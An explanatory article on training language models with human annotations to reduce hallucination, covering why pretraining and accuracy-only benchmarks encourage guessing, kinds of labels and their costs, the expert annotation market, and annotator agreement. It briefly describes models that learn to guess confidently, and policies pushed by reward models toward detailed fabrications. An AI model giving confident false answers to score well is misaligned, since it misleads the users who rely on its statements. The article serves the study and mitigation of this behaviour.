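# Training language models on human annotations to reduce hallucination

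## Hallucination and the stages of language-model training

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). A hallucination is a statement in that text that is false or that the source supplied with the request does not support. It usually reads as smoothly as the true statements around it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. The chatbots answered with a statistical term, an investment fund and something named "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots abstained (declined to state a fact).

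One way to reduce hallucination is to train a model on annotations, which are people's recorded judgments of its answers. An annotation can be a label on the whole answer, a mark on the false words, a corrected version, or a choice between two answers. How much annotation can help depends partly on why models make false statements, and much of the reason lies in how developers train them.

### Two kinds of hallucination

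*Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model's summary that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the source document puts it in Paris. An annotator can catch this error in seconds by comparing the summary with the document, without knowing where the tower is. The same comparison catches anything in the summary that the document never mentions.

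Other hallucinations are false claims about the world, with no source text provided to check them against. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard test) for hallucination, gives the example of a user who asks about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. The model describes the shop's unique collection of novels, but the shop doesn't exist. To establish that, an annotator has to search for it, perhaps in two languages, and the only evidence is that the search finds nothing.

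An answer can also be true but inconsistent with its source. In another of their examples, the document says that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars, and the model answers Paris when asked where they took place according to the document. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) uses the common terms for the two standards. Faithfulness is consistency with the given source, whether or not the source is true, and factuality is agreement with the world.

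Many authors use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" instead, but they define them differently. If a summary of an article about Paris adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest, *Theoretical Foundations* classifies this as extrinsic because it goes beyond the article. Bang and colleagues, however, use "intrinsic" for statements that the input does not support.

They also disagree with the rest of the field on a more substantive point, because they don't count a false statement as a hallucination if it agrees with the model's training data. If a model's data end in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, they consider it out of date. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The distinction has some merit because the remedies differ: newer information for outdated statements and abstention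 for hallucinations. But annotators can't look through a training corpus, though they can, with effort, find out whether a statement is false. The broader definition of hallucination, which includes every false statement, therefore fits their labels better.

### From next-token prediction to human judgments

Training starts with pretraining on a very large corpus of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model only to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that statements in the corpus are not labeled true or false, and that the model is trained only on examples of fluent language. The resulting base model continues text plausibly, which is not the same as answering questions.

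Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write or select good answers to a range of requests, and the model learns to produce similar ones through more next-token training. This does not automatically make the model more truthful. Bang and colleagues cite a finding by Gekhman and colleagues that teaching a model new facts at this stage can encourage hallucination.

The next stage is training on judgments, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these choices to predict which answer people would pick, and expresses this as a score. The language model (called the policy at this stage in the literature) then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.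 Nobody has to read the new answers, because the reward model replaces the raters, but it also reproduces their mistakes.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

The training corpus contains falsehoods, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model would produce false statements even if the corpus contained none. Their paper is the original version of the 2026 *Nature* article with the PGGB question.

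The claim applies only to models that match the probabilities of text in general reasonably well, which is what pretraining rewards. A model could avoid all errors by answering everything with "I don't know", or by reciting only its error-free corpus, but it would match those probabilities badly.

It works by comparing two tasks, producing a valid statement and recognizing one. Take a pile of statements in which half are true and come from the same distribution as the corpus, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Now use the model as a sorter: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and reject it otherwise. Write err for the probability that the model generates a falsehood and err_iiv for the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly (the subscript stands for "is it valid"). Then

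err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and the total the corpus distribution assigns to them.

The inequality follows from the two ways the sorter can err. If it accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood appreciable probability and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects a true statement, the model has given too little probability to something that belongs to the language. When δ is small, the model must still assign the right total probability to statements below the threshold, and where falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

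A model can be expected to make errors wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, and for every person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

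To estimate how often this should happen, the paper uses a result from Alan Turing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already applied it to language models, in a setting without questions or abstentions. Turing estimated that the probability of the next observation being something new is roughly the share of observations so far that are of things seen exactly once. For example, if many of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird may well be a new species.

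By the same reasoning, if 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind are missing from the corpus. The model has learned that a date belongs in that place but has no information favoring any particular date, so it spreads its probability over the possible dates and almost always generates a wrong one. The paper therefore concludes that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate how many are missing. The model may have memorized all of them, and the errors fall on the facts it never saw. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

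Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how hallucination changes with the share of training facts that appear only once. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year). As the share of facts appearing once went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The rate stayed below the share, which the theory allows because miscalibration also rose. Hallucination also increased with this share when they fine-tuned larger neural models on invented biographies. These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism under controlled conditions, but much weaker evidence for the size of the effect in a commercial model.

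The theory also has gaps. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times in a corpus, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues answer in the 2026 version that their result is only a lower bound, and that a neural network may store titles less well than a database. This reply is reasonable, but it means that the once-only argument doesn't explain a failure many users have encountered. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adds that a wrong answer need not come from guessing, since models also reproduce common human misconceptions.

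The argument assumes that the corpus contains no falsehoods, that each fact has a single fixed wording, and that later questions come from the same distribution as those in the corpus. These assumptions are unrealistic but harmless, since the authors expect more errors when any of them fails. Other conditions limit the result. The facts must be arbitrary, with no pattern that reveals the answer, and each question needs many possible wrong answers, so the once-only bound is of little use for yes-or-no questions. The framework also counts a long biography as one error whether it contains one false date or twenty.

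The assumption that matters most for annotation is calibration, which δ measures in a weak form. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because if the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions. Later training may not preserve calibration. The 2025 paper reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so after. The paper therefore says that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. For example, a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates.

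### Why models keep guessing

Later training may be able to remove hallucination, but it hasn't, and Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average if it answers and zero if it says "I don't know". Answering therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero, even if the model is guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

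A comparison from OpenAI illustrates the incentive. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The *Nature* version adds an experiment with four leading models, queried in February 2026. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced the number of false answers for all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy, for instance from 71 to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the method, even though all four models scored better with it when Kalai and colleagues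 subtracted a point for each false answer.

That establishes the incentive, but not how far developers have followed it. Neither version of the paper trains a model under both ways of scoring to compare the results. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations"; they act through the choices developers make about data and methods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical".

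Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, says in an article by IBM Think, the company's news site, that reinforcement learning discourages abstention more directly, within training itself, when it rewards only right answers. His colleague Kate Soule warns in the same article of the opposite failure, a useless model that says "I don't know" to everything. Changing pretraining to discourage abstention less also looks risky. Vempala told IBM Think that nobody fully understands why the present objective works so well, so a change might damage the model's general performance.

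### Where human judgments come in

Annotation adds statements labelled "false", which pretraining lacks. On the theory above, this should help with some errors much more than with others. OpenAI compares the hard cases to predicting a pet's birthday from its photograph, which a model can't learn to do from any number of labelled photographs. Similarly, labels on one set of obscure facts can't teach a model a different set. They might teach it to abstain when its probability is spread across many answers, and they can correct misconceptions that are repeated in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which RLHF and related methods reduced errors caused by such misconceptions.

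In ordinary RLHF, people choose the better answer, and truth is only one of their criteria. They also weigh tone, completeness and usefulness, they have biases, and they often don't know which of two dates is right. The reward model learns from these mixed judgments. If it favours length and confidence over accuracy, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns, the policy moves towards detailed fabrications.

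RLHF is only one way to use a human judgment. Suppose an annotator finds a false date in a model's biography of a chemist. The developer can have the date corrected and give the model the new version to imitate in SFT, or use the label to keep the faulty biography out of the training set. The developer can also train directly on the false and corrected versions as a pair, with a loss that makes the corrected version more probable relative to the false one and needs no separate reward model. Within RLHF, the developer can ask raters which biography contains fewer false statements instead of which one they prefer.

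## What annotators mark, and what it costs

Each of those uses needs a different record from the annotator. Annotators have to write corrections before a developer can train on them, and an annotator who only chooses between two biographies hasn't marked the false date in either.

Suppose a user asks for a short description of the Harwick Bridge and supplies a source text. According to the source, the bridge opened in 1932, Tom Reyes designed it, and it has two lanes. The model answers: "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1932. Ada Lorne designed it. It has two lanes." The second sentence is a hallucination, and the other two are correct.

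### Five ways to label one answer

| Form | What the annotator sees | What the annotator records |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | The request and the source | "Tom Reyes designed the Harwick Bridge, which opened in 1932 and has two lanes." |
| Preference label | The request, the source and two answers, one naming Lorne and one naming Reyes | The answer with Reyes is better |
| Yes/no label | The request, the source and the answer with Lorne | No, the source doesn't support the whole answer |
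| Span label | The same | "Ada Lorne": contradicts the source |
| Correction | The same | "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1932. Tom Reyes designed it. It has two lanes." |

Someone who writes an answer from scratch never looks at the model's answer, so the developer gets a good text for the model to imitate but doesn't learn that it tends to get designers wrong. The writer also takes as much care over the date and the number of lanes, which the model already had right, as over the designer's name.

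A preference label records only how two answers compare. If the second answer named Reyes but gave the bridge four lanes, each answer would contain one false statement, and the data would still mark one as better. The label also doesn't show whether the annotator checked the name or just liked the wording.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected both preferences and span labels from the same workers, on questions that came with Wikipedia passages. For the preferences, workers compared four answers to each question in pairs, six in all, and could declare a tie. They had to base each choice on all the errors they could find but weren't asked to mark them, so they did much of the work of finding mistakes while the data recorded only their choices. Wu and colleagues also dropped the ties, which left about 15,000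 of roughly 17,000 pairs for training, although a tie between two flawless answers means something different from a tie between two bad ones.

A yes/no label is absolute, which is its main advantage over a preference. The annotator judges a single answer, and "yes" means they found nothing wrong with it. But the "no" for the bridge answer also applies to its two correct sentences, and the label would be the same if all three sentences were false. The problem grows with length. In a twenty-sentence biography with one wrong date, nineteen true sentences are labeled "no".

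Span labels locate the error and can also record its type and the evidence against it. Under Wu and colleagues' instructions, a worker highlights the shortest stretch of words containing the error, one piece of information at a time, so the highlight would fall on "Ada Lorne" and not on the whole sentence. The worker then picks one of five types: irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable from the passages, or incoherent. For an inconsistent fact, the worker also enters the numbers of the passage and the sentence that contradict it. Anyone can then confirm the label in seconds and find the true name in the cited sentence.

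The rules also lose some information, because each span gets only one type and irrelevance takes priority. If the user had asked only when the bridge opened, a worker could have marked the sentence about Ada Lorne as irrelevant, and nobody would have recorded that it was false. In the study, 76% of spans were marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and 24% as factual errors. Because of the priority rule, the 24% probably understates how much of the text was false.

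Other projects divide errors differently. *LongNovel* (2026), a collection of summaries of novels for testing whether models can detect hallucinations, has eight types of factual error, such as wrong entities, numbers, relationships and causes. The wrong designer would be an "entity hallucination" there and an "inconsistent fact" in the earlier scheme, so a developer would have to convert between the two schemes before pooling their labels.

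Annotators also can't highlight an omission. If the model had left out the lanes, there would be no words to mark. Wu and colleagues therefore had workers mark any passage sentence whose content was missing from the answer, and found that 75% of the answers were incomplete. Without such labels, a model could learn to avoid errors by writing less.

A correction provides most of the information that the other forms of annotation do. Comparing it with the original answer shows which words changed, which gives a span label without a type. The two versions also form a preference pair that differs only in the designer's name. Any change by the annotator implies a "no", and the corrected text can serve as a written answer. However, a "no" or a preference isn't enough to recover the corrected text.

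This works only if annotators change as little as possible. Wu and colleagues had workers correct each answer after marking it, and told them to make minimal local edits and not to paste in a ready-made answer. If a worker had rewritten all three sentences about the bridge in better prose, the comparison would show changes everywhere, and a developer couldn't pick out the one that mattered.

Annotators also need the true fact to correct an error. An annotator who knows that Lorne is wrong but can't find the right name can only delete the sentence or write that the designer is unknown. A model trained on many such edits learns to leave things out or abstain. The developer may want that, but it differs from teaching the model to give the correct name, Tom Reyes.

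### Checking with and without a source

Without the source, the annotator would have to search for the bridge's designer, as with the Hong Kong bookstore. "Unverifiable" is fairly clear when the evidence is three passages, because an annotator can read them all. On the open web, the annotator has to decide when to stop searching, and two careful people may stop at different points.

Annotators still need some judgment even when they have passages to check against. Wu and colleagues exempted common sense from checking, such as the fact that a bicycle has two wheels, but not knowledge that is common only in one region or community. They acknowledged that this boundary can be subjective and told annotators to follow their best judgment.

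A label made by comparing text with a source records only whether the text is faithful to that source, so a developer shouldn't treat the mark on Ada Lorne's name as a judgment of factuality.

Checking can be slow even when annotators have a source. Some of the texts in *LongNovel* are about 100,000 tokens long, or roughly 75,000 words in English. An annotator reading 250 words a minute would need five hours to read one of these texts before starting to check the summary.

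To make the task manageable, *LongNovel* gave two researchers the source and a false summary next to a clean one, with no strict time limit. For each summary, the researchers recorded whether it contained a hallucination, which sentences were false, and why. They checked 204 of the 600 summaries in the test set. For the training set of 5,354, language models either planted the errors or judged the summaries. The side-by-side method helps because the differences show the annotator where to look. But a model's new answer has no clean counterpart until someone writes one, so the method suits checking a finished dataset better than labelling new answers.

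### Time and price per label

Wu and colleagues report that both of their annotation tasks took about 6 minutes and paid $1.65 per question on average, or $16.50 an hour. The base rate was $1.50, with a $0.30 bonus when there were three or more passages to read, which implies that about half of the questions had that many. One task was to mark and correct a single answer, and the other was to compare four answers in all six pairs, which works out at about $0.28 a pair. Labelling all 3,353 questions cost roughly $5,500 for each task.

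Writing an answer takes longer. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate of about 15 minutes per answer from the creators of the question set, whose answers average around 65 words. At $16.50 an hour, that would cost about $4.10 an answer. The comparison is rough because the writers and annotators were different people, but finding and fixing a mistake plausibly takes less time than writing the whole answer.

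Six minutes may be too low an estimate for other projects. The workers didn't have to search for evidence because they were given the relevant passages. They also had a human-written reference answer. Wu and colleagues included it only to make their comparison with other training methods fair and consider it unnecessary in practice, but a worker without it might well need more time. The price also doesn't include the researchers' own work reviewing about 70 qualification tests by hand, selecting 15 workers, and monitoring the annotations throughout.

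Preferences can be cheap when each one is a separate small task. In 2023 the LLaVA-RLHF project, which trained a model that answers questions about images, collected 10,000 preferences for $3,000, or $0.30 each. The source there is an image, which an annotator can take in at a glance.

The table shows what $3,000 buys at these prices. With three votes, three people label each item independently and the majority decides.

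| Kind of label | Price | Items with one vote | Items with three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One preference, LLaVA-RLHF | $0.30 | 10,000 | 3,333 |
| Six preferences among four answers, Wu and colleagues | $1.65 | 1,818 questions (about 10,900 pairs) | 606 questions (about 3,600 pairs) |
| One answer with errors marked and corrected, Wu and colleagues | $1.65 | 1,818 | 606 |
| One written answer, at the same hourly pay | about $4.10 | about 730 | not applicable |

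Much of the difference in cost between span labels and preferences comes from how they are counted. The same $1.65 paid for either one marked and corrected answer or six comparisons, so a span label appears to cost more than five times as much as a preference. The six comparisons contain less information than six separate ones would, because they all concern the same question and follow from a single ranking of four answers.

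On a fixed budget, collecting three votes per item cuts the number of labelled items to a third. Whether this is worth the money depends on how often a single annotator is wrong. A majority is easy to find for yes/no labels, but three people who mark the same error may highlight different words, and three corrections may all be right but worded differently.

### When the annotator has to be an expert

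Almost anyone can compare two names in a three-sentence source, but annotators need training to judge whether a model has described a drug interaction or a legal deadline correctly, which makes their work more expensive. Fortune (2024) described companies hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists to label data. William Falcon, chief executive of the AI company Lightning AI, told the magazine, "You now need a lawyer to label stuff", and called it a crazy use of legal hours.

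Prices for single expert labels rarely become public. According to Verdict, a business news site, an annotation by someone with an advanced degree costs up to $100 at Scale AI, a large supplier of labelled data. That is the maximum across many kinds of complex task, and it is about 60 times what Wu and colleagues paid. At $100 each, $3,000 buys 30 labels, enough for ten items if three annotators label each one.

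Written answers from experts can cost even more. According to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, at least 300 people earned $100 an hour for answering specialist questions, which took about two hours each on average. An answer therefore cost about $200, nearly 50 times as much as the 65-word answers above. One question was to compare methods for studying variants in regulatory DNA and make a recommendation for a budget under $50,000. OpenAI used the answers to help its models handle similar questions.

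Hourly rates are easier to find. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, gives figures from the pages of Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to produce training data for AI laboratories. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* carries a Wall Street Journal report on the people who work for Mercor. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* and Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* relay Bloomberg's reporting. The newsletter Ben's Bites summarizes a Financial Times profile of Mercor.

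| Work | Pay per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Simple annotation tasks | $12–25 | Dagens PS |
| AI trainers, average across the industry | $31 | Dagens PS |
| Describing and rating videos | up to $45 | Mint |
| Software engineers | up to $120 | PYMNTS |
| Lawyers | $60–150 | Dagens PS |
| Civil rights attorneys | up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicists | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Doctors | $110–250 | Dagens PS |
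| Radiologists | up to $375 | Ben's Bites |
| Start-up chief executives and venture capital partners | up to $1,000 | Slashdot |

Most of these rates are advertised, and many are upper limits, so they are weak evidence of typical earnings. *The AI Training Rate Card*, AITraining.jobs' tracker of job advertisements, found that median advertised rates for law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another.

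If a doctor could mark and correct an answer in the same six minutes as the Mechanical Turk workers, the label would cost between $11 and $25 at the doctors' rates in the table. The same label from an attorney at $400 an hour would cost $40. These estimates are optimistic because answers that need an expert tend to be longer, and the expert may also have to look things up.

Code is partly an exception. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report on people who train AI systems, points out that a program can automatically test whether code compiles and prints the right output. Nobody has to pay an engineer to check those things. Financial analysis, advertising copy and most medical advice have no comparable test.

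The cost of checking facts on the open web is hard to estimate because the time varies widely from claim to claim. If a search takes ten minutes, for example, and the annotator earns the industry average of $31 an hour, checking one claim costs about $5 and checking an answer with ten claims costs about $50. Wu and colleagues paid $1.65 per answer when they supplied the passages. On these assumptions, supplying the passages would save far more money than choosing the cheaper of preferences and span labels.

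Labels also go out of date. Alex Ratner, who runs the data-labelling company Snorkel AI, told Fortune that customers have to relabel data over time to keep it current. If engineers widened the Harwick Bridge to four lanes, a correct label on the third sentence would become wrong.

### The market in 2025 and 2026

Perrigo (2025) recounts in *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* that Scale AI started with contractors in countries such as India, Venezuela and the Philippines, who earned pennies per task. By mid-2025, each of the leading AI companies was spending around $1 billion a year on human data, Garrett Lord of Handshake, a recruiting platform that supplies AI trainers, told Perrigo. Lord has an interest in giving a large figure, but other reports make it believable. Google had planned to pay Scale AI about $200 million in 2025, according to Reuters'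 *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Verdict reports that Google accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024.

These figures cover every kind of human-labelled data, which has many uses besides factual checking, so none of them is a budget for reducing hallucination.

Mercor's payments show how quickly the expert part of the market grew. Around the time of its funding round in October 2025, the company said it paid more than $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total, according to Fast Company Middle East. The Financial Times profile gives figures of $95 an hour and about $2 million a day. By 2026, Mercor's own pages listed an average of $111 an hour and more than $4 million a day, Dagens PS reports. The average may have risen because Mercor hired more doctors and fewer video captioners, rather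 than because the same work became better paid.

The hourly rates also suggest higher incomes than most people earn from this work. According to the Financial Times figures, about 30,000 experts share $2 million a day. That is roughly $67 each, or about 40 minutes of work at the average rate, so most of them must work part-time or with long gaps. 凤凰网 describes a former journalist called Katya whose project stopped two days after she started and never resumed.

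The laboratories pay more than the annotators receive. Sacra, a research firm for investors, estimates that 60 to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue goes to contractors. At that share, a laboratory pays about $160 to $185 for an hour that earns the expert $111. The estimate roughly fits the company's other figures, since $4 million a day is about $1.5 billion a year and Dagens PS reports annualized gross revenue of more than $2 billion in June.

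In much of this work, experts write the questions as well as label the answers. Experts at Mercor write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems that are hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answers, in the sense of correction used above. Their time is expensive, and this method avoids spending it on answers that were already right. But because the questions are chosen to make the model fail, the errors in the data are not a representative sample of the errors that users meet.

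A newer kind of annotation is the checklist. On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and then detailed criteria for what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours. A checklist for the Harwick Bridge might require an answer to include the year 1932, the name Tom Reyes and the two lanes. Unlike a label on one answer, a checklist applies to every later answer to the same question, so the cost per answer falls with each use. But it covers only what its author thought of. If it had no entry for the designer, an answer that named Ada Lorne could pass.

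On her next project, Katya judged whether chatbots had followed instructions and used a suitable tone, not whether their answers were factually correct. The conversations were often with people who seemed to be practising their English.

At the lower end of the market, one company promised Swedish-speaking annotators €26 an hour or more, but workers reported earning as little as €3, according to the Finnish broadcaster Yle, cited by Dagens PS. Unpaid hours lower the real rate further. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers, lists unpaid time spent training and waiting for work among its complaints.

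Companies also spend money monitoring their annotators. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught some of them doing so. Such cheating is especially harmful when annotators are labeling hallucinations, because the model they consult may make the same errors as the model they are checking.

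Time limits are another risk for factual work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. An annotator who has the source text can still check Ada Lorne's name within such a limit, but one who has to search for it loses pay if a thorough search runs over.

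## How far annotators agree, and what their errors do to training

Two careful people can read the same answer and label it differently. When they do, either one of them is wrong or the instructions didn't settle the case, and a developer who trains on the labels passes that error or ambiguity on to the model. Researchers measure how often this happens by having several people label the same items independently and comparing the results.

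### Measuring agreement

Suppose Anna and Ben label the same 100 answers. They both mark the same 15 as hallucinated and the same 70 as clean. Of the other 15, Anna alone marks 8 as hallucinated and Ben alone marks 7. They agree on 85 answers, so their raw agreement is 85%.

They would agree on many of these answers even if they never read them. Anna marks 23 answers in total and Ben marks 22. If they had placed those marks at random, both would mark a given answer with probability 0.23 × 0.22, or about 5%, and both would pass it with probability 0.77 × 0.78, or about 60%. Luck alone would therefore produce about 65% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from that level towards perfect agreement:

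κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators.

Kappa can be very low when one label is rare. Suppose Anna and Ben again agree on 85 answers, but 83 are clean and only 2 are hallucinated, with the same split of 8 and 7 on the rest. Chance agreement rises to about 83%, and kappa falls to about 0.13. The low kappa is a fair warning for someone who wants to find hallucinations, because Anna and Ben agree on only 2 of the 17 answers that either of them marked as hallucinated. Some researchers consider the low value a flaw in the measure, since the two still agree on most answers.

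Gwet's AC1 instead estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers that the annotators marked. It rises from 0.77 in the first case to 0.82 in the second, while kappa falls sharply. The same gap appears in real data. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.823 on 170 labels, and 0.939 on the same labels with AC2, a version of AC1 that allows partial credit. A kappa from one project is therefore not comparable with an AC1 from another.

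A common measure of agreement on span labels is intersection over union, the number of characters both annotators marked divided by the number at least one of them marked. If Anna highlights "Ada Lorne" in the Harwick Bridge answer and Ben highlights the whole sentence, they share 9 of 22 characters, so their score is 0.41.

*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its dataset of answers about images. Asked in French what a black sheep was doing, a model answered that it was grazing and described its lowered head. All three annotators labelled this as an invention. One highlighted the whole answer, another marked two long stretches, and the third marked four shorter ones. They agreed completely that there was an error and on its type, but the overlap between their marks averaged only about 0.59.

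### Why the reported figures differ

Published agreement on hallucination ranges from mediocre to nearly perfect. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement near the bottom of that range for TRIVIA+, a set of answers to questions about supplied articles, built to test hallucination detectors. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement, for a set of 4,000 Arabic questions and answers. In *Halluverse-M3* (2026), Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues used a language model to plant one error in each correct text and asked people to confirm it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers checked model-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of fault.

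| Source | What annotators judged | What they checked it against | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Whether a sentence is false or unverifiable | Wikipedia passages | 92% (raw) |
| Wu and colleagues | Whether part of a sentence is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | The question | 83% (raw) |
| Wu and colleagues | Exactly which words are wrong | Wikipedia passages | "Low", no figure |
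| Hosking and colleagues | Whether an answer is factually wrong | Only the request | AC1 0.64 |
| Hosking and colleagues | Whether an answer refuses the request | Only the request | AC1 0.94 |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether an article supports each sentence | Articles averaging 9,300 characters | Fleiss' kappa 0.46 |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues | Whether an edited text contains an error, and of which type | The original text | Kappa 0.83 in English, 0.79 in Arabic, 0.76 in Turkish, 0.74 in Hindi |
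| Bekhouche and colleagues | Whether an answer is hallucinated | A verified answer | Kappa 0.92 |
| Bekhouche and colleagues | Exactly which words are wrong | A verified answer | Overlap 0.83 |

Much of the spread in agreement comes from differences in what annotators had to check. Anyone can see that an answer refuses a request, but the crowdworkers had to know or look up whether a product description was true. AC1 also tends to exceed kappa when errors are uncommon, so the crowdworkers' AC1 of 0.64 might be even lower as a kappa, the measure the other projects used.

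A short, verified answer makes the annotators' job much easier. The Arabic answers average about 30 words, and the experts had already revised or removed every question with more than one defensible answer. The TRIVIA+ annotators also had sources, but these were articles averaging roughly 1,500 words, and the longest was 94,000 characters.

Annotators also had to make finer decisions about what counts as support. In one example from their guidelines, an answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the quoted passage just says "Docter". The guidelines tell annotators to choose "not mentioned" even if they know Docter's job, because they should not use outside information about specific people.

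The 0.92 comes from two research assistants reviewing records that an expert had already labelled, so it reflects how rarely they objected to the expert's labels. People tend to go along with an existing answer, so two annotators working without seeing each other's labels would probably have agreed less.

Planting errors also raises agreement. Abdaljalil and colleagues showed annotators the original text next to the edited one, much as *LongNovel* did with its summaries, so the annotators only had to find the difference and name its type.

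Mickus and colleagues provide the best evidence that planting errors affects agreement, because the same annotators labelled both answers with planted errors and model answers. The annotators agreed more on answers in which human writers had deliberately put a mistake than on randomly chosen answers from any of the five models in the study. The gap was no larger than the differences between models or between languages, but it suggests that agreement on planted errors overstates the agreement a developer will get when annotating a model's own answers.

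Agreement also drops as the marking gets finer. Bekhouche and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.92 on whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 on which of five broad types of error it contained, and 0.80 with 22 narrow types. Wu and colleagues' workers rarely highlighted exactly the same words, so the researchers trained on whole sentences for factual errors and on parts of sentences for irrelevance. They also discarded irrelevance marks shorter than five words, most of which carried little information or came from very strict workers.

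Wu and colleagues' 92% is raw agreement, but it can be roughly converted to kappa. About a third of the sentences in their factual training data contained an error. If both workers marked errors at that rate, 92% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.82. For irrelevance, where nearly half of the parts contained an error, 83% would correspond to about 0.66. With the passages in front of them, the workers seem to have agreed more about facts than about relevance. The paper also states that agreement was higher on each type of error than on which of two answers was better, but it gives no figure for the comparisons.

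### Rewriting the instructions

Annotation instructions cause some disagreements. Gressel and colleagues found this problem while testing a tool that reads a language model's internal activity and lists the instructions the model has been following. In their study, a hallucination is an instruction the tool made up rather than a false claim about the world, but annotators had the familiar difficulty of deciding whether a loosely worded item was a paraphrase or an invention.

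Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.532 on their first attempt, below the project's required 0.70. The team then rewrote the rubric to distinguish unsupported additions from acceptable paraphrases, implied constraints and minor differences in wording. On a second set of items, kappa rose to 0.746.

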